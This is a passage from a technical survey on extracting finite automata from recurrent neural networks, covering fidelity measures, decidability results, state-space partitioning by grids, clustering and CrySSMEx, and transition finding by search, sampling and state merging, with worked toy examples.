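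### Measures for probabilistic outputs

Networks that predict the next symbol output probabilities, which an automaton will rarely match exactly. Researchers therefore use measures that allow for degrees of agreement. The word error rate compares only the top predictions:

word error rate = (number of prefixes after which the automaton and the network have different most probable next symbols) / (number of prefixes tested)

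A prefix here is the part of a string read so far. The same formula measures accuracy instead of fidelity if the comparison is with the symbol that actually comes next in a text. In speech recognition, "word error rate" instead means a count of word edits.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares the ranking of the top k symbols. Let p(s) be the network's probability for symbol s after a given prefix, let a₁, …, aₖ be the automaton's k most probable symbols in order, and let n₁, …, nₖ be the network's. Then

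NDCG = [p(a₁)/log₂2 + p(a₂)/log₂3 + … + p(aₖ)/log₂(k+1)] / [p(n₁)/log₂2 + p(n₂)/log₂3 + … + p(nₖ)/log₂(k+1)]

averaged over the prefixes. For example, suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.2 to the end of the string, while the automaton ranks b first and a second. The word error rate counts this as a plain error. With k = 2, NDCG gives 0.615/0.689, or about 0.89, because the automaton has the right two symbols in the wrong order.

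The third measure compares the probabilities of complete strings. If N(w) and A(w) are the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to string w, then

largest difference = max over all strings w of |N(w) − A(w)|

The measures miss different kinds of error. If the network gives 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b, and the automaton gives 0.51 and 0.49, the word error rate is 0 and NDCG is 1, both perfect scores. The largest difference does depend on the size of the probabilities, but long strings barely affect it because their probabilities are so small. For example, if a model over the single symbol a stops with probability 1/2 at every step, its strings of ten or more symbols have a total probability of 1/1,024. Another model could match it on shorter strings and divide the remaining probability quite differently among the longer ones, and the largest difference would still be below 0.001.

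### What an algorithm can decide exactly

All these figures normally come from a sample of strings. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) asked whether an algorithm could compare a network and an automaton exactly. They considered recurrent language models with one hidden layer, rational weights and unlimited numerical precision. Some results apply to the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with 0. Others apply to any computable activation function but require the network to be consistent, which here means its string probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

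| Question | Network | Strings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match a given probabilistic or weighted automaton exactly? | ReLU | all | undecidable |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | ReLU | all | not computable |
| Does it give a value of at least c to any string that a given DFA accepts? | ReLU | all | undecidable |
| Does it match a given automaton exactly? | ReLU | up to length m | EXP-hard |
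| Does any string's probability differ by more than c from a probabilistic automaton's? | consistent, any computable activation | all | decidable |
| Does any string's probability differ by more than c from a probabilistic automaton's? | consistent, any computable activation | up to a given length | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved in exponential time.

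The first result relies on an older theorem that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera take a network that simulates a program and has one hidden unit that stays at 0 until the program halts. While the unit is at 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to the symbol a and 1/2 to ending the string, as does an automaton with one state. When the program halts, the network's probabilities change. The network and the automaton therefore give every string the same probability exactly when the program never halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

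Real computers have limited precision, so a network has finitely many hidden states and an exact comparison is possible in principle. But 100 hidden units with 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰ states. The EXP-hardness result has a narrower practical meaning, because its proof uses a one-letter alphabet, which has only m + 1 strings of length up to m. Checking them takes exponential time only relative to the number of digits needed to write m. The more immediate obstacle is the number of strings over larger alphabets, since two letters already give about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings of length up to 50.

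The third result concerns verification. Given a DFA that accepts exactly the forbidden strings, no general algorithm can determine whether the network, with a cut-off of c, accepts any of them.

A simple algorithm for the decidable case goes through all strings in order, compares the two models' probabilities and keeps a running total for each model. Once both totals reach 1 − c, no remaining string can have a probability above c in either model, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. The algorithm's weakness is that it assumes consistency. Marzouk and de la Higuera mention an earlier proof that no algorithm can check whether a ReLU network is consistent.

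The NP-hardness proof also leaves room for practical methods. It turns a logical formula into a nondeterministic probabilistic automaton and compares that automaton with a network that ignores its hidden state, so the difficulty comes from the automaton. The argument extends to other types of network and to limited precision but does not cover deterministic automata. It also depends on tiny differences in probability, which are below one in 100 million for a formula of 20 variables with the suggested parameter. For a tolerance such as c = 0.01, a search can ignore every continuation of a prefix whose probability is at most c in both models, since a string is never more probable than its prefix. Each model has fewer than 100 prefixes above that limit at any length.

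If a network accepts or rejects inputs, a single input on which it and the extracted automaton disagree proves that they are not equivalent. Agreement on a sample is not proof of equivalence, although query-based methods can use it to give probabilistic guarantees.

### Consistency

Researchers define consistency slightly differently. Zhou requires rule sets to give the same classifications on a test set, while Jacobsson requires different networks trained on the same task to yield equivalent rules. Two automata that differ only on strings outside the test set can meet Zhou's definition but not Jacobsson's.

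Consistency can also conflict with fidelity. If two networks are each 95 per cent accurate and make their errors on different strings, two automata that reproduce them perfectly will agree on only 90 per cent of strings. The lower consistency reflects a real difference between the networks. A method that always extracts an automaton rejecting every string would be perfectly consistent, however poorly that automaton matched the networks.

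The evidence on consistency is mostly indirect. Jacobsson cites 1992 work by Giles and colleagues in which automata extracted at successive stages of training eventually became equivalent. In the same year, Omlin, Giles and Miller extracted automata from increasingly fine divisions of the hidden-state space, and took equivalence among these automata as a sign that the network would do well on new strings.

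Wang and colleagues use a related measure, the success rate, which is the share of extracted automata that classify every test string correctly. They made 130 extractions per grammar from second-order networks, varying the initial hidden state and the number of clusters. The success rate was 100 per cent on grammar 1, 50 per cent on grammar 3 and 75 per cent on average. This measure combines consistency with accuracy, so a method that returned the same wrong automaton every time would be consistent but have a success rate of 0.

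### Comprehensibility and size

Most papers measure comprehensibility by counting states, but the count depends on convention. The automata that Slimi and colleagues extract for Tomita grammars 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 each have one state fewer than the minimal DFA because they reject a string when no transition fits, and so don't need a garbage state. A person also has to read the transitions, and their number grows with the alphabet. A complete DFA with four states has 8 transitions over two symbols and 200 over fifty.

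Minimization reduces the number of states and can remove information about the network. For example, a network that checks for an even number of a's might form four clusters, one for each combination of parity (even or odd) and last symbol read. Minimization reduces the four states to two, which is correct for the language. But if the network's errors on long strings all begin in the cluster for "even, last symbol a", a developer who sees only the minimized automaton can't discover this. The number of states in a minimal automaton therefore measures the complexity of the extracted language, and the network may organize its states quite differently. The unminimized automaton is also an imperfect record of the network, because its size depends partly on how the method divided the hidden-state space.

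Whether people find small automata easier to use is a separate question. In 2006, Jacobsson wrote that nobody had directly evaluated the comprehensibility of rules from recurrent networks, though extraction had clearly been informative in some cases. Later practice hasn't changed much. The three metrics that Wang and colleagues defined in 2018 don't cover comprehensibility, and Slimi and colleagues report the number of states. A direct test could give people an automaton and ask them to predict the network's answers or locate an error. Readability matters less for verification, because a program can search an automaton that no person could read.

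### The trade-off between fidelity and size

A larger automaton can usually match a network more closely. Suppose a network accepts the strings of n a's followed by n b's for n from 1 to 10, and rejects everything else. An automaton that accepts these strings only for n up to k needs 2k + 2 states, including the garbage state. Its agreement with the network on the strings the network accepts depends on how often each n occurs in the test set.

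| k | States | Agreement if all n are equally common | Agreement if each n is half as common as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 20% | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 30% | 88% |
| 5 | 12 | 50% | 97% |
| 10 | 22 | 100% | 100% |

A 12-state automaton looks almost as good as a 22-state one when short strings dominate the test set, but it misses half of the accepted strings when all lengths are equally common. A four-state automaton that accepts one or more a's followed by one or more b's gets every accepted string right, but makes errors on rejected strings such as aab.

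*NN2Rules* (2022) reports similar diminishing returns for rules from non-recurrent networks. Its full rule list always agrees with the network, but the first few rules account for most of the fidelity. Those few rules may be the better choice for a user who wants an explanation, but verification needs the full list.

Jacobsson therefore wanted algorithms that refine their rules gradually and let the user choose between fidelity and comprehensibility. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) concludes that a single point on this trade-off is not enough to evaluate a method. One method may have higher fidelity at 5 states and another at 50, so a fair comparison has to report fidelity at several sizes, on the same test strings.

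## Dividing the network's state space into discrete states

The size of an extracted automaton depends primarily on how the method divides the hidden-state space. A coarse division puts hidden states that behave differently into one region, while a fine one produces many regions that behave alike. The boundaries can come from a fixed grid, the distances between hidden states, what the network does next, or the network's training.

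### A grid over the state space

Giles and colleagues (1991, 1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) used the simplest division. They cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells for a network with N units. They then searched from the cell containing the network's start state until they found no new cells.

The extraction procedure continues from only one hidden state per cell, the first one it reaches there. Each cell therefore has exactly one successor for each symbol, so the resulting machine is always deterministic. The first hidden state also determines whether the whole cell accepts or rejects. Jacobsson gives an example with two hidden units and q = 3, in which one cell contains both accepting and rejecting hidden states and gets the label of the first one reached.

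The user starts with q = 2 and raises q until the automaton classifies the whole training set correctly. For the steep toy network, where reading b replaces h with tanh(3h) and reading a replaces it with −tanh(3h), q = 2 is enough. The two cells are the negative and positive halves of the line, and the transitions between them form the correct automaton for recognizing strings with an even number of a's.

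With q = 20, each cell is 0.1 wide. The start state, 0.85, is in the cell from 0.8 to 0.9. After one symbol, h is 0.988 or −0.988, and it stays in one of the two outermost cells from then on. The search finds three states, because the start has a cell to itself. The start cell and the positive outer cell both accept, and for each symbol, a or b, they lead to the same next cell, so minimization merges them and returns the two-state automaton.

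The shallow network, which has 0.9 in place of 3, also gives the right automaton, but with many more states before minimization:

| q | Steep network, states found | Shallow network, states found | After minimization, either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 200 | 5 | 41 | 2 |

The shallow network's h shrinks a little with every symbol, so a finer grid separates more of the values it takes as it approaches zero. The steep network's h settles almost at once, so there are few distinct values for the grid to separate.

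For both toy networks, therefore, the minimized automata agree as q increases, which is the sign of good generalization that Omlin, Giles and Miller (1992) looked for. Both networks do classify strings of every length correctly.

Agreement across several values of q is evidence only about the hidden states that the search has examined. Suppose the shallow network accepts only if h is above 0.01 instead of 0. After 37 symbols, the size of h has fallen below 0.01, so the network rejects every string of that length or longer. Grids with 2, 20, 200 and 1,000 intervals still give the same two-state automaton as before, because the search stops following h once two successive values fall into the same cell. A grid with 2,000 intervals is fine enough for the search to reach the error.

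The rule for choosing q also favours accuracy over fidelity, since it compares the automaton's answers with the correct labels rather than with the network's answers. With a coarse grid, the automaton can leave out some of the network's mistakes. Jacobsson reports that the extracted automata sometimes generalized better than the networks they came from.

The number of possible cells grows very quickly with q. With ten hidden units, q = 2 gives 1,024 cells, q = 3 gives 59,049 and q = 20 gives about 10 trillion. A network normally visits only a small fraction of them, so the search can still finish. But the grid is equally fine everywhere, so the user may have to refine the whole space just to separate two hidden states that lie close together.

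### Clusters and distance

Clustering methods place the regions where the hidden states are. Zeng and colleagues (1993) used k-means. It assigns each recorded hidden state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Frasconi and colleagues (1996) arrived at a similar method, apparently on their own. The number of regions is k regardless of the number of hidden units, so k-means can in principle handle larger networks than a grid can.

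The clustering result can depend on where the centres start. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) used this dependence by clustering repeatedly from new random centres until the regions gave a deterministic machine, although this is not guaranteed to happen.

K-means assumes that hidden states belong together when they are closest to the same centre in straight-line distance, so the boundary between two regions lies halfway between their centres. On the steep network with k = 2, the centres end up near 0.99 and −0.99, and the boundary is near zero, in the middle of a wide gap. The shallow network has no such gap, so a small error in the boundary's position can put states in the wrong region. When k-means with k = 2 is run on that network's hidden states for all 63 strings of up to five symbols, the centres are at about 0.391 and −0.376. The start state at 0.85 pulls the positive centre slightly outward,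 which moves the boundary from 0 to 0.007.

The automaton built from these 63 hidden states is correct for strings of every length, but the regions are unreliable for interpreting the network's state on long strings. After 40 symbols, every value of h is below the boundary, so both accepting and rejecting hidden states lie in the region that stands for "odd number of a's".

A self-organizing map, which Tiňo and Sajda (1995) used, also assigns each hidden state to its nearest reference vector, but its reference vectors are connected in a fixed pattern. During training, the vector nearest to each new hidden state moves towards that state, and so do the vector's neighbours in the pattern. This adds the assumption that regions next to each other in the pattern should contain similar hidden states. Tiňo and Köteles (1999) replaced the map with a structure that can adapt its connections.

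Alquézar and Sanfeliu's hierarchical clustering method merges states in an order determined by distance and uses the labels of the training strings to decide when to stop, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. Jacobsson cites a later study by Alquézar and colleagues in which automata extracted this way did better on average than the networks.

All these methods treat nearby hidden states as similar, which can be wrong. Noel Sharkey and Jackson pointed out in 1995 that a network's output layer may map neighbouring hidden states to different outputs and distant ones to the same output. In the shallow network, 0.1 and −0.1 are close together but give opposite answers, whereas 0.1 and 0.85 are far apart and give the same answer whatever symbols follow. Jacobsson adds that the problem is worse in recurrent networks, because a hidden state affects all later outputs as well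 as the current one. He concludes that the regions should group hidden states by function, and that it matters less whether they form compact clouds.

### Splitting by what the network does next

CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), the algorithm in the second part of Jacobsson's thesis, applies this idea. The machines it builds are "substochastic" because the probabilities of the transitions from a state on a given symbol can add up to less than 1, which happens when the data contain no example of that symbol in that state.

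The algorithm works from a recording of the network on a set of input strings. Each entry in the recording consists of a hidden state, the symbol read, the output and the next hidden state. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the whole hidden-state space as one region. The first machine has one state, and every transition leads back to it.
2. For each region, check whether the symbol read determines the output. If it doesn't, pick the symbol that leaves the output most uncertain, take the hidden states in which the network read that symbol, and label each with the output that followed.
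3. If the outputs are certain but the next region isn't, pick the symbol that leaves the next region most uncertain and label the hidden states with the region that followed.
4. Split the region so that hidden states with different labels are separated.
5. Build a new machine from the recording and merge any states that the recorded outputs give no reason to distinguish.
6. Stop if every recorded combination of state and symbol has one output and one successor. Otherwise, return to step 2.

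The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a region r and a symbol x,

H = −Σ p(y | r, x) log₂ p(y | r, x)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. It is 0 when the output is certain and 1 bit when two outputs are equally likely.

The split in step 4 uses distance only to draw boundaries between groups of hidden states that already have different labels. The algorithm averages the hidden states that share a label to get a new centre for that label, then assigns every hidden state to the nearest centre. If some hidden states end up on the wrong side of a boundary, the algorithm splits the pieces again until each piece contains only one label, then joins the pieces with the same label. A region can therefore consist of several separate parts of the space.

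Jacobsson illustrates the process with a network of two hidden units that predicts the next letter in a random sequence of the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu". The vowels are predictable and the consonants aren't, so the output is either a vowel or a general "consonant" symbol. In the one-state machine, the output is most uncertain when the input is i, which is followed half the time by another i and half the time by a consonant. This gives an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.92 bits for u, which is followed by another u two times out of three. The algorithm therefore first separates the hidden states just before the first i of a syllable from those just before the second.

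The next round separates hidden states by their outputs after u, which gives three regions. Two of them appear equivalent in the data, so the algorithm merges them even though they don't touch. The output is now always certain, but u can lead from one of the two remaining regions to either of them, so the third round splits that region according to where u leads. The result is a deterministic machine with three states that reproduces the network's behaviour throughout the recording.

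The machine is not reliable for other inputs. Some transitions are missing because the network never received certain letters while its state was in certain regions, and the machine also produces outputs for endless runs of i or u, which never occurred.

Missing transitions make the merging in step 5 harder than ordinary minimization. Suppose the data show that states Y and Z behave differently, but contain too few transitions from state X to distinguish it from either. X could be merged with Y or with Z, but not with both, because Y and Z differ. In the thesis, two states merge only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same set of states, so X stays separate. Jacobsson tested his procedure for finding indistinguishable states on examples but had no formal proof that it works for every machine.

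One of his other, harder experiments used 100 networks with two hidden units, all successfully trained to predict strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n from 1 to 10. CrySSMEx extracted a deterministic machine with 11 states from every network, in nine or ten rounds. Eleven states are enough because the machine only has to track how many b's would complete the string, from 0 to 10. An even grid typically had to divide the same space into at least 40 × 40 cells before it gave a machine that matched the network, and that machine had between 25 and 70 states.

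These results came from recordings of 200 strings of each length. With only ten of each, the algorithm could get stuck in a loop in which merging undid the previous split. Skipping the merging step broke the loop but left more than 11 states. Strings with n above 10 also caused problems for some networks. In some cases the machine correctly reproduced an error by the network, such as predicting the first a of the next string too early at n = 11, but in others it seemed to grow without end.

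A second experiment used a network with 1,000 hidden units and more than a million weights, for which even a grid with two intervals per unit would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Jacobsson fed it 10,000 random inputs and recorded only whether its output rose, fell or stayed the same. Six rounds gave a 19-state machine that matched the whole recording. This shows that the method can handle many dimensions, but the network was an easy case because it was untrained and its weights were all between −0.01 and 0.01, so the effect of earlier inputs faded quickly. With larger random weights, the machine sometimes grew so large that the algorithm found no deterministic version in a reasonable time.

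The hardest case was not a neural network at all but the equation

s(t+1) = a · s(t) · (1 − s(t))

with the same three outputs. For some values of a, s runs through a repeating cycle, and for others it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two values of s grow over time. At a = 3.5, s repeats every four steps, but two states are enough because it alternately rises and falls. For six chaotic values between 3.7 and 4, the algorithm never reached a deterministic machine. Later machines usually predicted more symbols correctly before their first error, but the number of states needed per correct prediction grew exponentially. At a = 4, the extraction ran out of memory in its fifteenth round.

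The stopping condition in step 6 may therefore never be met, but the user can stop at any round and keep the machine built so far. That machine may describe the network badly. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici show this with a network that predicts the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The network has 1,000 units with fixed random connections, followed by a trained layer of ten units. They recorded the network processing 200 such sentences and grouped its predictions into five classes: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" and end of sentence.

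The first split gave a machine with five states, one for each class. The network always predicted a grammatical continuation on these sentences, but the five-state machine didn't keep track of whether the noun was singular or plural. After "that", it moved to the singular or the plural verb with fixed probabilities, whatever noun had come before. It could also predict the end of the sentence too early after "woman". The five-state division was too coarse to show that the network handles agreement between noun and verb, and a user who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the network ignores it. The next machine had seven states.

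Jacobsson and colleagues also changed the merging rule so that X, Y and Z from the earlier example go into one state, even though Y and Z are known to differ. They acknowledge that under this rule a single state without outgoing transitions would collapse the whole machine into one state, though this didn't happen in their experiments. The division therefore depends on the rule for handling missing data as well as on the network. Unlike k-means from random centres, CrySSMEx gives the same result every time on the same recording, but that result may not be the only reasonable one.

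### Networks trained to have discrete states

Another approach is to train the network so that its hidden states fall into clear groups. Das and Das suggested this in 1991, and Das and Mozer (1994, 1998) developed it. Das and Mozer assume that the task requires a finite set of discrete states and that each hidden state is one of these with some noise added. Their network includes a clustering step that estimates the discrete state, and the clusters develop along with the weights during training. If training succeeds, turning the network into an automaton is trivial.

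The correction also prevents drift, in which small deviations accumulate over a long string until the hidden state crosses into the wrong region. In the shallow toy network, for example, h can no longer shrink if it is moved after every symbol to whichever of 0.85 and −0.85 is closer. The corrected network has exactly two hidden states and accepts the same strings as the original. The two-state automaton describes the corrected network completely, but it leaves out the shrinking of h in the original.

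State-regularized networks, which Wang and Niepert introduced in 2019, apply a similar correction with k learned centres. At each step, the network compares its hidden state with every centre, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the hidden state with the weighted average of the centres. A temperature setting controls how much the largest weight dominates. At a low temperature, the average is almost identical to one centre, and that centre serves as the automaton's state.

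Instead of using centres, a designer can give the network a state vector with one entry for each possible state of the automaton. During training, the entries are probabilities that add up to 1, and a penalty pushes one of them towards 1 and the rest towards 0. For extraction, the designer sets the largest entry to exactly 1 and the others to 0, so that each step selects one state. The number of entries can start at the number of nodes in a prefix tree of the training data, which is always enough to reproduce those data. After extracting and minimizing the automaton, the designer trains a new network with one entry per state of the minimized automaton, and repeats the process until the number of states stops falling. This procedure searches for a small automaton that fits the data, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest, and the data may not be enough to determine which automaton is correct.

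Such networks can show that a certain number of states is enough for a task, but not that an ordinary network trained on the same task uses those states, because the special training may have ruled out the ordinary network's solution. Jacobsson also notes that extraction methods developed for specialized networks may not work on others, and cites Tickle and colleagues' view that methods for existing networks are more attractive.

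The method of Koul and colleagues in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* comes closer to explaining an existing network because it starts from one that is already trained. It records the hidden states and observations of a network that plays games. It then trains a small additional network to compress each hidden state into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s and to reconstruct the hidden state from that code. A second such network does the same for the observations. The method inserts both networks into the original one at the points where these vectors pass through, and further training can repair any loss in performance. The hidden-state codes then become the states of a finite machine, and the observation codes become its input symbols.

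For the video game Pong, this gave a perfect player with three memory states and ten distinct observations, which shows that little memory is enough to play Pong well. The insertion and further training may have changed the network's behaviour, so whether the extracted player also describes the original depends on how often the two choose the same action. A researcher who still has the original network can measure this directly.

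Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, go further and prove that their extracted machines are correct. They train small networks to control a device that moves over a grid of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The networks learn from traces of a hand-designed expert, which contain the symbols it read and wrote and the moves it made, but not its internal states. For each symbol x, the network has a matrix A[x], and it updates its hidden state by

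h(t) = A[x(t)] h(t−1)

with no squashing function. Two further matrices for each symbol determine what to write and where to move.

Their main extraction method again uses distance. It joins all recorded hidden states that lie within a distance ε of each other, directly or through a chain of others, and treats each connected group as a state. If a group has several successors for the same symbol, the method merges these successors and continues until the machine is deterministic or a contradiction appears. A contradiction means that the grouping is inconsistent with the recorded behaviour, so the method halves ε and starts again.

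In a second version of the network, each column of the matrices is a probability distribution. Further training adds, for each column p, the penalty 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0 only when one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Choosing the largest entry in each column then gives the discrete machine directly.

Some of the networks learned to add binary numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested, from 25 traces of addition with numbers of at most three digits. Eight proofs, which hold for inputs of any length, cover machines extracted for addition, for multiplication and for simulating any Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer) that works on binary input. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them and wrote programs to check the finite parts.

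But they apply to the extracted machines, and extend to the networks only under further assumptions. For the distance-based method, the assumption is that no further input would change the extracted machine. The evidence is one example in which the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. Testing alone can't settle the matter in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and calculate a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

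They also constructed a 14-state machine that reproduces the 11-state expert's behaviour on all binary additions within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. The training data were therefore not enough to determine the right rule, and the networks that learned it must have done so partly because of how they were built and trained. Ordinary recurrent networks trained on the same kind of traces also reached the longest binary tests, but the eight proofs concern only machines extracted from the specially designed type. For that type, the number of hidden units usually matched the expert's number of states, which is not known in advance when the task has no known automaton.

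## Finding the transitions: search, sampling and state merging

After dividing the hidden-state space into regions, a method has to find the transitions between them by searching or sampling. State merging does neither, because it starts from a prefix tree that already has transitions.

### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search comes from Giles and colleagues (1991), who applied it during training as well as afterwards. It goes through these steps:

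1. Put the network in its start state and note which region contains that state.
2. Try every symbol from this hidden state, and record the region that each one leads to.
3. If a region is new, store the hidden state that was reached there and add the region to a queue. If the region is already known, record the transition and go no further.
4. Take the next region from the queue and repeat steps 2 and 3 from its stored hidden state, until the queue is empty.

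In the shallow toy network, reading b replaces h with tanh(0.9h), reading a replaces it with −tanh(0.9h), and the network accepts if h is above 0. Suppose a grid divides the range from −1 to 1 into three equal cells, with boundaries at −1/3 and 1/3. The whole search then consists of four tests:

| Searching from | Stored h | Symbol | Next h | Cell reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive cell | 0.85 | b | 0.644 | positive, already known |
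| positive cell | 0.85 | a | −0.644 | negative, new |
| negative cell | −0.644 | b | −0.522 | negative, already known |
| negative cell | −0.644 | a | 0.522 | positive, already known |

The search stops without finding the middle cell, and the two cells it finds form the correct automaton for strings with an even number of a's.

A machine found this way is always deterministic. It is also always complete, meaning that it has a transition for every symbol in every state, because the search tries every symbol in every region it finds. The procedure guarantees both properties for any network, even one whose hidden states do not move consistently between the regions, such as the shallow network. After four b's, its h is 0.375, which is still in the positive cell, but a fifth b takes it to 0.325, in the middle cell. The search never continues from 0.375, so the finished automaton does not show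 this conflict.

Zeng and colleagues' version has the same two properties, but it continues from cluster centres, which may be hidden states that no string produces.

The number of tests is the number of regions found times the number of symbols, and Jacobsson considers the method especially sensitive to the size of the alphabet. He also expects many of the transitions to be irrelevant when the input has structure, because the search tries symbols in places where they never occur. For example, Schellhammer and colleagues studied simple sentences using ten word categories, so an automaton with 18 states has 180 combinations of state and category. Only 62 of these had a transition in the automaton they built from the text. A search would have had to find transitions for the other 118 too.

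### Sampling and its conflicts

Sampling avoids these irrelevant transitions by recording the network as it processes real input, such as its training data. The extracted machine may be nondeterministic, because hidden states in one region can have conflicting successors or outputs. It may also be incomplete, because some symbols may never occur in some regions.

When the shallow network processes random strings of at least five symbols, with a and b equally likely, its hidden state always enters the middle cell at the fifth symbol and stays there. The middle cell therefore contains about equal numbers of accepting and rejecting hidden states. Each outer cell contains only one kind, but its transitions conflict.

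The network starts in the positive cell. After one, two, three or four symbols, it is in the positive or the negative cell with equal probability. Moves from the first four positions in a string stay within the outer cells, and the move from the fifth position enters the middle cell. The average numbers of moves per string are therefore:

| Cell that the network leaves | Moves to the correct outer cell | Moves into the middle cell | Ratio |
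|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 to 1 |
| negative | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 to 1 |

The ratios are the same for a and b separately. Longer strings don't change them, because all the additional moves take place inside the middle cell.

A method that keeps only the most frequent transition for each cell and symbol therefore discards every move into the middle cell. This makes the middle cell unreachable from the start and leaves the correct two-state automaton.

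Keeping all the transitions gives a nondeterministic machine, which by the usual convention accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. If the middle cell is labeled accepting, the machine accepts every string, because any string can enter that cell at its last symbol. If the cell is labeled rejecting, the machine happens to accept the right language, because only paths that stay in the outer cells can end in acceptance. But the hidden states in the middle cell are split about evenly, so labeling it by majority vote is close to random. Attaching probabilities to the transitions doesn't solve the problem either, because on a long string the machine would almost certainly end up in the middle cell, and its answer would no longer depend on which symbols it had read.

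Search and the frequency rule both give the right machine here, but their results depend on where the boundaries are. If the boundaries are at −0.6 and 0.6, the only hidden state in the negative cell is −0.644, and both symbols take it into the middle cell. Both methods then return a machine that goes to the middle cell one symbol after the first a and gives the same answer from then on.

The frequency rule can also hide errors that appear in the sample. For example, the version of the shallow network that accepts only if h is above 0.01 rejects every string of 37 or more symbols, so it rejects every string in a sample of random 50-symbol strings. With boundaries at −1/3 and 1/3, the frequency rule still returns the two-state automaton, which accepts half of those strings, because the rule cuts off the middle cell, which contains the evidence of the error.

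### The frequency rule and the rescue state in practice

Early sampling methods dealt with conflicts differently. Watrous and Kuhn split intervals, but Jacobsson finds their procedure vague and thinks it may need help from the user. Tiňo and Sajda (1995) used an algorithm to remove inconsistent transitions, which could fail in some circumstances. Jacobsson could not tell how these methods handled missing transitions, and suggests that the machines may have been too small for the problem to arise.

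When a state had several successors for the same word category, Schellhammer and colleagues kept the most frequent one, and they did the same for conflicting outputs. If the automaton's current state had no transition for the next category, the automaton jumped to a "rescue state", an existing state chosen in advance, and predicted a noun, the most common category in the text.

The choice of rescue state can decide whether the automaton is correct. For example, if a sample from the shallow network contains only the strings bbb and abb, the sample has no transition for a from the negative cell. The automaton is then correct by luck if the rescue state is the positive cell, but it rejects every string that contains an a if the rescue state is the negative cell.

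For the sentences, Schellhammer and colleagues handled missing transitions by sending the automaton to the state whose inputs came earliest in the sentence on average, on the assumption that it should start again. They then tried each state of a ten-state automaton as the destination. With their original choice, the automaton predicted 52 per cent of the categories correctly. Across all ten states the figure ranged only from 49 to 54 per cent, although between 10 and 20 per cent of the transitions were missing. The state that led to the fewest missing transitions did not give the most accurate predictions.

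Removing the rare transitions from the ten-state automaton also made little difference to its score, which fell from 53 to 51 per cent as the number of transitions dropped from 45 to 23. Larger automata did better. The score rose from 43 per cent with six states to 60 per cent with 18, but no further with 20 or 22. The network itself, which had nine hidden units, scored 69 per cent.

These figures measure accuracy on the training text and barely constrain fidelity, because the automaton and the network may be right about different words. With scores of 60 and 69 per cent, the two could agree on anything from 29 to 91 per cent of the predictions. A trigram model, which predicts the next category from the previous two, scored 62 per cent with only 42 rules, so it was both more accurate and more compact than the 18-state automaton.

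Schellhammer and colleagues thought its main advantage was comprehensibility. In their eight-state automaton, for instance, three states follow a noun, and each corresponds to a different usual position of the noun in the sentence: after about three, five and a half, or six and a half words. A reader can see from this that the network's states carry information about position as well as the latest word.

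### Merging the nodes of a prefix tree

State merging doesn't require choosing regions first. It starts with a prefix tree of sample strings. For example, the strings aa, ab, ba and bb give a tree with seven nodes: the empty string, a, b and the four strings. The tree is already a deterministic automaton, but it has no loops, so it can't accept any string outside the sample. Merging nodes creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length.

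In the shallow network, h is positive after the empty string, b, aa and bb, and negative after a, ab and ba. Merging each group into one state gives the two-state automaton directly. For example, the transition from b to ba becomes a transition from Even to Odd, and the one from a to aa becomes a transition from Odd to Even.

A state-merging method must decide which nodes to merge. Alquézar and Sanfeliu (1994), in *A Hybrid Connectionist-Symbolic Approach to Regular Grammatical Inference*, proposed their method because clustering alone did not guarantee an automaton that agreed with the training examples. Their method merges the closest hidden states but stops before a merge would contradict an example, so the automaton is always deterministic and consistent with the examples. Because the examples carry the correct labels, this consistency does not guarantee that the automaton matches the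 network. If the network misclassifies a training string, the automaton will not reproduce the error.

Merrill and Tsilivis, in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, instead label every node with the network's own answer for that prefix. They merge two nodes if both of these conditions hold:

- the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both;
- the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the user sets.

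The merged state keeps all the transitions of both nodes and the hidden state of one of them. It may then have two successors for the same symbol, which makes the machine nondeterministic, but a standard procedure can convert it into an equivalent DFA. The DFA is then minimized.

The cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In a network with one hidden unit, it is 1 for two values with the same sign and −1 for values with opposite signs. For the shallow network, the method therefore merges all positive values into one state and all negative values into another, however small h has become. It then finds the right automaton from a tree of any depth that contains the necessary transitions.

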